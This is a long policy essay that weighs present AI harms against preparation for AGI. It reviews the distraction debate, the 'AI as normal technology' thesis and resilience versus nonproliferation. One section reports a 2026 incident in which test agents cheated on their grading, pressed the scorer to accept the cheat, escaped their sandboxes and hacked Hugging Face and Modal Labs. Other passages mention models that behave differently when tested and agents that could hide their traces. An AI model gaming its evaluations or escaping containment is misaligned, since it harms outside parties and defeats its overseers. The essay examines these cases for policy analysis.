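"Stochastic Parrots" is a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In March 2023 the researchers who wrote it answered the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media reproducing prejudice and polluting public information, and power collecting in a few hands. They named some of the people affected, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, and artists whose work companies have taken. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed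 campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Part of the case for putting present harms first is that they are certain, while those of AGI are conjectural. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that replies to critics who argue this way, cites *Nature*'s call to discuss "actual risks" and a *Washington Post* piece that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Yet every risk is hypothetical until the harm occurs, and governments routinely pay to prevent floods and epidemics that may never come. A harm can also be certain without it being certain that a programme will reduce it. Criminals are known to use cloned voices, but the minister still has to estimate how much of this fraud another hundred inspectors would stop. She can probably estimate that much better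 than the effect of any AGI programme, because she has records of earlier enforcement. This is a real advantage, but it comes from knowing more about the remedy rather than from the certainty of the harm.

The other part of the case is about duty. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. It criticizes longtermism, which it defines as the idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives an expected loss that outweighs any harm confined to the present. The paper accepts that future people matter and that we should leave them a decent world, but it objects to calculations in which their number overrides what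 we owe to people now.

Their objection succeeds against that arithmetic, but the case for preparing doesn't need it, and Shulman and Thornley's calculation didn't use it. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, most of the people it might harm are alive now and have the same rights as an artist or a gig worker. Nobody can say which of them it would harm, just as nobody can name the people a product-safety rule will save. Loi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that near-term and long-term perspectives must stay at odds until longtermists give up their calculations, because a minister can prepare for AGI without making those calculations.

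### Rules that officials can test

AlgorithmWatch examined language models' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. According to Loi and colleagues, the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can correct this kind of fault, and researchers can test the fix at the next election.

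Regulation can improve in the same way. Suppose it is illegal for hiring software to favour one ethnic group over another. An inspector can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare how often the software recommends each group. If she finds a gap, she can order a correction and repeat the test. After a few years, her office will know which tests catch offenders and which penalties change their behaviour, and parliament can amend the law. She could not start testing compliance with a rule for AGI until AGI existed.

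But knowing about a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) recall that recognition software from companies such as Google, Apple and Meta mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported the problem in 2015, and by their account it was still occurring more than eight years later. They also point out that companies often build and sell tools for predicting crime or choosing employees without adequate evidence that the tools work. Regulators need the power to act on what they learn, and campaigners for present victims are often asking for that power.

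The two agendas also overlap in what can be tested now. Government testers already measure whether current frontier models would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and they can revise those tests with each new model. So the argument from testing supports their work as much as it supports inspecting hiring software. It counts mainly against detailed rules for systems that nobody has built, which Leicht also expects to miss what matters. Like Gans's case for learning by using AI, it holds only where society can undo its mistakes.

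### Who gains from talk of AGI

*The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate costs of AI by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, society should build more data centres and leave the climate to AGI. The chapter also criticises the claim that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, because it gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI their citizens already live with. DAIR objected similarly in 2023, describing the race to build larger models as a set of decisions driven by profit.

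Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future too vague to check. Unlike ordinary hype about a product, deep hype doesn't have to end in disappointment. Companies can present AGI as imminent when they want investment and light regulation, and as distant when someone asks for results. They can even sell a remedy for its effects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is also behind Worldcoin, which offers an identity and financial system for a world changed by AI.

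Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss. If AI stays under control, its profits are safe, and if AI kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots would cost the company money this year. *AGI Hype*, an essay on why industry benefits from a focus on existential risk, sets out these incentives in a table, here in shortened form:

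| | Rules aimed at today's AI | Rules aimed at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | The rules don't fit the new technology; the effect on industry is unclear | The rules may be relevant; the effect on industry is unclear |
| AGI doesn't arrive | The rules limit what companies can do with AI, which is bad for industry | Companies sell ordinary AI with few limits, which is good for industry |

The bottom right-hand cell depends on the assumption that rules aimed at AGI don't affect today's products. That is true of some rules, such as a power that begins only when AGI exists. But a limit on the computing power used in training, or a duty to secure model weights, costs a developer money whether or not AGI ever comes. The essay's author concedes that fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but expects competition between countries to push safety aside in practice. One commenter replied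 that choosing policies only for a world without AGI would be a serious mistake if AGI were near. The author answered that nobody should base policy solely on what companies say, and suggested weighing research from the whole field and dividing effort accordingly, an approach that many people who want to prepare for AGI could accept.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the premises behind the accusation that existential risk is a distraction. The first is that talk of existential risk, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the rise. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then worried people.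 More investment could also pay for work on present problems. Another premise is that technology executives dominate the discussion, but many academics and others who don't share the executives' interests signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so this reply also comes partly from an interested party.

The complaint that people treat AGI as inevitable is fair to some company leaders but less fair to most forecasters. Loi and colleagues quote Altman's claim that OpenAI now knows how to build AGI, alongside MacAskill and Moorhouse's statement that current trends would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. MacAskill and Moorhouse are making a conditional claim about trends. People who campaign to stop the development of AGI also don't think it is inevitable.

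The Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, is a better precedent for AI Now's case. Its promoters promised new military capabilities and played on fear of Japanese competition, yet the programme failed to meet even its own goals. This is a good reason to distrust a company that wants public money to reach AGI before China does, but a much weaker reason to refuse to fund testers or contingency plans. The minister can sort proposals by asking what burden each would place on developers before AGI arrives. She should suspect that a developer's proposal is a distraction if it would place no burden on developers before then.

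### Whether AGI is too ill-defined to plan for

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, describes how the definition of AGI changed during a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI. They began with a system that could do anything a person can do behind a computer, but better, then moved to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems" and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet the last definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but according to press reports, the company's agreement with Microsoft defines it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

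Salvaggio also co-wrote the *north-star* paper, which makes the academic version of the argument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" for people who set research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. A shared word hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build. Talk of AGI also encourages bad science, because nearly any result can count as a step towards a goal nobody has specified. A definition based on economic value looks technical but contains a judgment about what matters. Researchers may pursue a goal mainly because of money or luck, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark. They may also put off deciding what a system is for, in the hope that a general one will serve every purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", after the shortcuts in software that take programmers more work to repair later.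 Finally, the people the technology will affect, and experts in other disciplines, have little say in the goal.

They recommend replacing one vague goal with many specific ones and involving more people in choosing them. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. They admit they can't rule out that this could work, but they think the words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural force that interested parties will keep projecting hopes and fears onto them, however carefully researchers define them.

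This is persuasive advice to a research field about its goals, but a government has to respond to what companies build, even if the companies have chosen a poor goal. Officials also prepare for pandemics without knowing which pathogen will cause the next one. The advice to be specific does help them when they need precision, as in writing a legal trigger or comparing two forecasts. If a plan covers "a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help", testers know what to look for, and the drafters don't have to agree on a definition of AGI.

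The vagueness also makes it hard to dismiss AGI as remote. Salvaggio argues both that the concept is ill-defined and that AGI is unlikely in the near term. For the second claim he cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. The survey also predates March 2025, so it can't reflect the models released since.

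### Whether AGI talk crowds out present problems

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

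Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

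The table shows the estimated effects of reading about catastrophic risks. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
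| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

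If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the seven estimated effects on perceptions of those harms should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The third experiment's published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that effect, so a small fall remains possible. The paper's title is therefore more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. Still, participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, and the headlines didn't change that order.

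These ratings come from members of the public who had just read five headlines. People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings. If it gives four of its ten yearly AI hearings to AGI, present harms get only six, unless concern about AGI persuades it to hold four more. The experiments don't show which outcome is more common, what years of repeated coverage do, or what editors leave out to make room for that coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the dangers of treating AI as human, likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and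 regulators' attention.

The evidence that critics offer about institutions is mostly anecdotal. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. That money would not necessarily have gone to victims of biased software otherwise, since the foundation might have spent it on something unrelated to AI. Loi and colleagues also describe a fellow whom the foundation's programme placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but to show that it drew attention away from present harms, critics would need to find out what the senators dropped from their agenda as a result.

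Belsunces Gonçalves writes that a Senate hearing in May 2023 and the open letter calling for a pause set off a wave of worldwide coverage of AI's dangers. He doesn't count articles, and he places the letter six days after the hearing, although it came out in March. At the hearing, Altman warned about the dangers of AGI, but the psychologist Gary Marcus told the senators that AGI was not that close. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins, write that alarmist coverage often follows existential themes. Researchers would also need to know whether stories about discrimination or privacy became rarer as alarmist headlines multiplied.

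Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. They say that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, any shift of attention from present harms to extinction is more likely among officials and funders than among voters.

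Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey that offers some evidence about experts' priorities. The survey asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9% and misinformation with 8.8%. Existential risk came 16th with 3.4%.

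That is low, but only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy. Another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% human disempowerment. If no answer fell into two of these groups, about 10% of the researchers worried most about something that preparing for AGI is meant to address. "Malicious use" could also mean anything from a fake voice to a biological weapon. And people may not want to fund work on their greatest worry, since they may think others already fund it well. The survey that Salvaggio cites comes closer to measuring priorities. In it, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. But that was a choice about what to build, and someone who feared AGI would have answered the same way.

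### How far present rules prepare for AGI

Critics of the focus on AGI often reply that governing present systems is the best preparation. Loi and colleagues want today's decisions to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They describe a route to collapse in which human rights violations weaken democracy, leaving society unable to coordinate against threats to its existence, and they consider it about as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing AI can worsen other existential risks. For example, people who no longer trust any source of news may ignore warnings in a pandemic. The paper describes itself as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely such effects are, which a minister would need to compare this route with others.

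A commenter on *AGI Hype* argues that most present harms arise in ways that resemble the dangers of AGI in kind, though not in intensity, so rules designed for present harms may help with both. How much they help depends on the rule.

Legal access for audits carries over to AGI better than auditing skill does. A law that lets outside auditors see training records and test unreleased models gives officials access they would also need for far more capable systems. Developers would provide some of that access if they disclosed their training data and model designs, as DAIR demands. But an auditor who has spent ten years comparing hiring decisions across ethnic groups hasn't learned from that work how to catch a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

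Incident reporting gives a government a contact at each company and a record in which it can spot trends. This helps with dangers that first appear in a mild form, such as AI agents that exceed their instructions, but not if the first serious incident is irreversible. If the law defines an incident as an injury to a customer, even mild cases may go unreported, because a developer wouldn't have to report a model that evaded controls inside its own laboratory.

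Liability encourages companies to look for faults before they release a product, and that habit could carry over to more dangerous models. But liability is a weak safeguard against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

Some preparations for AGI have no counterpart in the present-harms agenda. Rules on discrimination or privacy don't give an official the power to halt a training run, nor do they start negotiations on a treaty that may take seven years or more to bring into force. If AI spreads slowly, the government may have time to add these later. If the minister doesn't want to rely on that, she can use her present-harms bill to require reports of control failures inside laboratories and to let auditors test models before release, but she will have to add those clauses deliberately.

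## The case that AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they think people can keep control of it, as they do of other tools, and its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change the way they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a minister could use this year's bill to govern the systems already in service and write further laws as more capable ones come into use.

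The view doesn't rule out AGI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. Whatever the right word, the minister needs to know what would slow the technology's effects once it exists.

### From invention to adoption

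Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new working practices, norms and laws. Narayanan gives an example from programming in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who create simple apps with it are early adopters.

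AI products take time to develop because errors outside the laboratory can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied data for better software, but they needed more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for the road. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in the test data but didn't help doctors who hadn't yet noticed the illness.

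Adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. The benefits took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to appear in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's economic effects would be gradual even if research on its methods sped up without limit.

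*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that AI will spread slowly. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles to adoption. It also thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. For example, millions of people continued to treat the chatbot Grok as an authority after its owner had briefly withdrawn it. The group is probably right about consumer products, and about industries where one bold company can force its rivals to follow. Its point is weaker for hospitals and aviation, where regulators can stop the boldest company. The argument about self-improvement depends on whether AI can greatly speed up its own development, which experts still dispute.

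### Capability and power

An AI could be dangerous before it changed the economy, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a second argument. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Human biology has hardly changed, they argue, but knowledge and tools have given people today far more power than their distant ancestors had. On their account, growing capability leads to disaster only if it gives an AI great power and people then lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore concentrate on keeping AI from gaining that power, while those who fear superintelligence concentrate on giving it the right goals because they doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power.

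Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. People can also monitor a system, build in automatic stops and give it access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their argument would be somewhat weaker if either prediction turned out to be wrong.

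The reasoning assumes that good behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that can do this could pass the tests and then act differently in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

Competition might also push companies to hand power to AI too early. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in self-driving cars the more careful company, Waymo, got ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. They concede that competition did not reward caution in social media, because harms are hard to trace to a company's algorithm. Their analysis excludes military AI, so a minister can't rely on it for defence policy.

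### Resilience or nonproliferation

Measures against one possible future can make another worse. If a superintelligence might escape control, a government would want only a few closely watched companies to have the most capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, worry more about people using it to gain wealth and power over others, and confining it to a few companies adds to that danger. They doubt that a compromise would work, so they look for policies that would remain useful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions are wrong.

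One such policy is to reduce uncertainty. Researchers know very little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover only some of what goes wrong. Governments can fund better research and require companies to report how people use their systems and how those systems fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favor resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover. A fraudster might use AI to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing her password. The model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for fraud from one meant for marketing, so a rule requiring it to refuse fraudulent requests would block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against biological weapons by controlling dangerous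 materials and screening orders for them.

A reviewer on Jotwell, where law professors review scholarship, reads the essay as saying that any preparation for superintelligence today would turn out to be misdirected. The essay doesn't go that far, since it also recommends early warning systems and more technical experts in government, partly in case its forecast is wrong.

Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain the most capable AI, for example through licences, controls on chip exports or a ban on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. It would also leave society dependent on a single barrier that one leak of a model's weights could break. And if many products used the same few models, one flaw would expose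 them all, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

A barrier that eventually fails can still cause delay, and the value of that delay depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, capped at half the quantity sold to American customers. According to the title of a Brookings article on the decision, *if superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* the controls.

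### Thompson's challenge and the 2026 reply

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing he has seen about AI. He notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable.

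Thompson then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. AI that can write its own code might build a better model, which would build a better one still, and the first country to start this process might gain a lasting lead in wealth and power. Earlier inventions would be a poor guide, because cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also stresses that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't foresee. He concludes that AI is abnormal and associates that view with "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

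Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. They point out that slow diffusion explains only why jobs will change gradually. It doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability, and on how well society has prepared.

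Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example by emergency decree. Voluntary testing before release is fairly mild by this standard, and it could give defenders time to prepare. Requiring a government licence for every capable model would be much more extreme, and hard to enforce. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

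For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no person could match, and it has become a standard tool for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as evidence that society can cope with such abilities without drastic measures. They admit that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

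They warn that a government that neglects resilience may be forced into restrictions that are "more onerous and less effective". Resilience needs legislators, agencies and many local institutions to act together, while a president can restrict an AI company alone, so restriction is tempting when ordinary policymaking is slow. If training then became much cheaper, the restrictions could fail and leave the country with no resilience to fall back on. This should persuade a minister who dislikes emergency powers to fund resilience early. But their advice also has a weakness. They blame the neglect on the poor state of American policymaking, and a government that hasn't protected its hospitals in years may not manage it in the few months before a new capability spreads.

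### How fast AI had spread by late 2026

Only 37% of the 1,719 people in a 2026 McKinsey survey across 97 countries said AI contributed to their organizations' operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. Many companies had added AI tools without changing how they worked, as factory owners once did with electric motors. Yet demand for AI was growing fast. In April, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* that the industry seemed to be moving from a shortage of customers to a shortage of computing power. By October, according to Arab News, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, five times the 2023 total.

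These facts are compatible. A few programmers can use a great deal of computing power while the rest of their company works as before, and the debt reflects what lenders expect of AI rather than what it has achieved. Reaching 37% less than four years after ChatGPT isn't obviously slow either, given that electricity took nearly 40 years to affect national productivity. But contributing to one firm's profits is much easier than affecting national productivity. The figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, but their prediction covers decades, so less than four years of evidence can't confirm it.

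Even if AI spreads slowly, the rules may come late. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) answers the investor Marc Andreessen, who has compared resistance to AI with the British laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Parliament fully repealed those laws in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. Drivers largely ignored the speed limits that followed, and Parliament scrapped them in 1931. In 1934 barely a tenth of households owned a car, yet cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. Britain didn't introduce and enforce a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas until 1935. Deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Ordinary policy worked, but it came almost 40 years after the repeal, and people who didn't own cars suffered most from the delay.

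### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment where it was supposed to work alone. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. Hundreds reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to learn how the test graded them. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents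 also breached Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI says in its own technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it didn't intend to release. This fact matters most for the diffusion argument, because no customer had bought the model and no organisation had changed its working practices to use it.

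In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise "primarily" from deployment rather than development. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes a later version without that qualification: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." The break-in refutes the later version and is compatible with the earlier one only because "primarily" allows exceptions.

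There may be many exceptions to this slow spread. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* summarises an argument by the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch that AI has to be right nearly all the time across many tasks to replace a worker, but may need to succeed at hacking only about half the time to be dangerous. An attacker with a 50% chance of breaking into each of ten unrelated targets has a better than 99.9% chance of getting into at least one. The unreliability that slows adoption therefore gives little protection against attack.

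Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they call the incidents "primarily a security story", arguing that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI didn't use them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in methods of control because today's won't work on more capable agents. They also think the episode supports their view that danger grows gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

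Their diagnosis fits the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. But that failure makes it harder to rely on companies to use the methods they have. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed as well, so the problem wasn't confined to OpenAI.

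It is less certain that danger will keep growing visibly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get". The Nation quotes her reasons, which are that later groups of agents could cover their tracks better and that AI companies could paper over the problem. The order of events gives her some support, because the public was warned only after the victim detected the attack and chose to disclose it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* notes that OpenAI reportedly learned of it only when Hugging Face published an account on 16 July.

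The defence of Hugging Face is also evidence in the dispute over nonproliferation. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company had to use Chinese models against the attackers instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's best ones, because the Trump administration had allowed the American models' release only with limits on their hacking abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restrictions would take tools away from defenders. Better controls inside OpenAI could have stopped the unreleased prototype, while neither allowing nor banning open release would have. A government can require such controls without deciding who may have powerful AI.

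Resilience still needed much improvement that autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #191* described an October leak that revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use, a day before the fix was available. He expected many little-visited sites never to recover. In November, his *AI #195* reported another rise in incidents, including crashes that companies blamed on hurried repairs.

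### A planner who gives the view 70%

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as the median outcome but don't give it a probability. Even if the minister thinks it 70% likely, she should judge its economic and security claims separately, because the evidence that jobs will change slowly is better than the evidence that society can contain attacks. A hospital may need stronger defences next year even if its staff do the same work for another 20 years.

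Much of her programme doesn't depend on the exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect government expertise, incident reporting and defences against known dangers to help however AI develops, so she can fund these whether the figure is 70% or 100%. The figure matters for measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to publish their models' weights. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't withdraw weights that are already public.

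The table compares three policies for a very capable model, using invented values for the benefit or harm of each. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any such calculation, but it shows how much depends on the last 30%.

| Policy | Value if AI is normal | Value if it isn't | Average at 70% | Average at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 10 | −40 | −5 | 10 |
| Give defenders access six months before publishing | 8 | −10 | 2.6 | 8 |
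| Never publish | −3 | 0 | −2.1 | −3 |

With these values, the six-month delay is best for anyone who thinks the view has between about a 48% and a 94% chance of being right. A permanent ban is best below that range, and immediate publication is best above it. If the minister treated her 70% as certainty, she would publish immediately, which is the worst of the three options at 70%.

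## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Some preparations help only if AGI arrives within a few years, and others take a decade to produce results. A minister dividing an AGI budget between them has to consider both how likely each arrival time is and its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AGI arrives then. The weight a scenario deserves is its probability multiplied by its leverage, so the likelier date doesn't automatically deserve the larger share.

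Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 10% chance of coming early and a 40% chance of coming late. An extra million spent preparing for early arrival would avert 50 million of harm if AGI came early, and an extra million spent preparing for late arrival would avert 8 million if it came late. On average, the extra million would avert 5 million of harm if spent on early arrival and 3.2 million if spent on late arrival, even though late arrival is four times as likely.

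### Which date offers more leverage

People who favour work on early arrival argue that few others are doing it, so each extra researcher makes more difference. If AGI takes 20 years, governments and foundations will have that long to notice the danger and pay for solutions.

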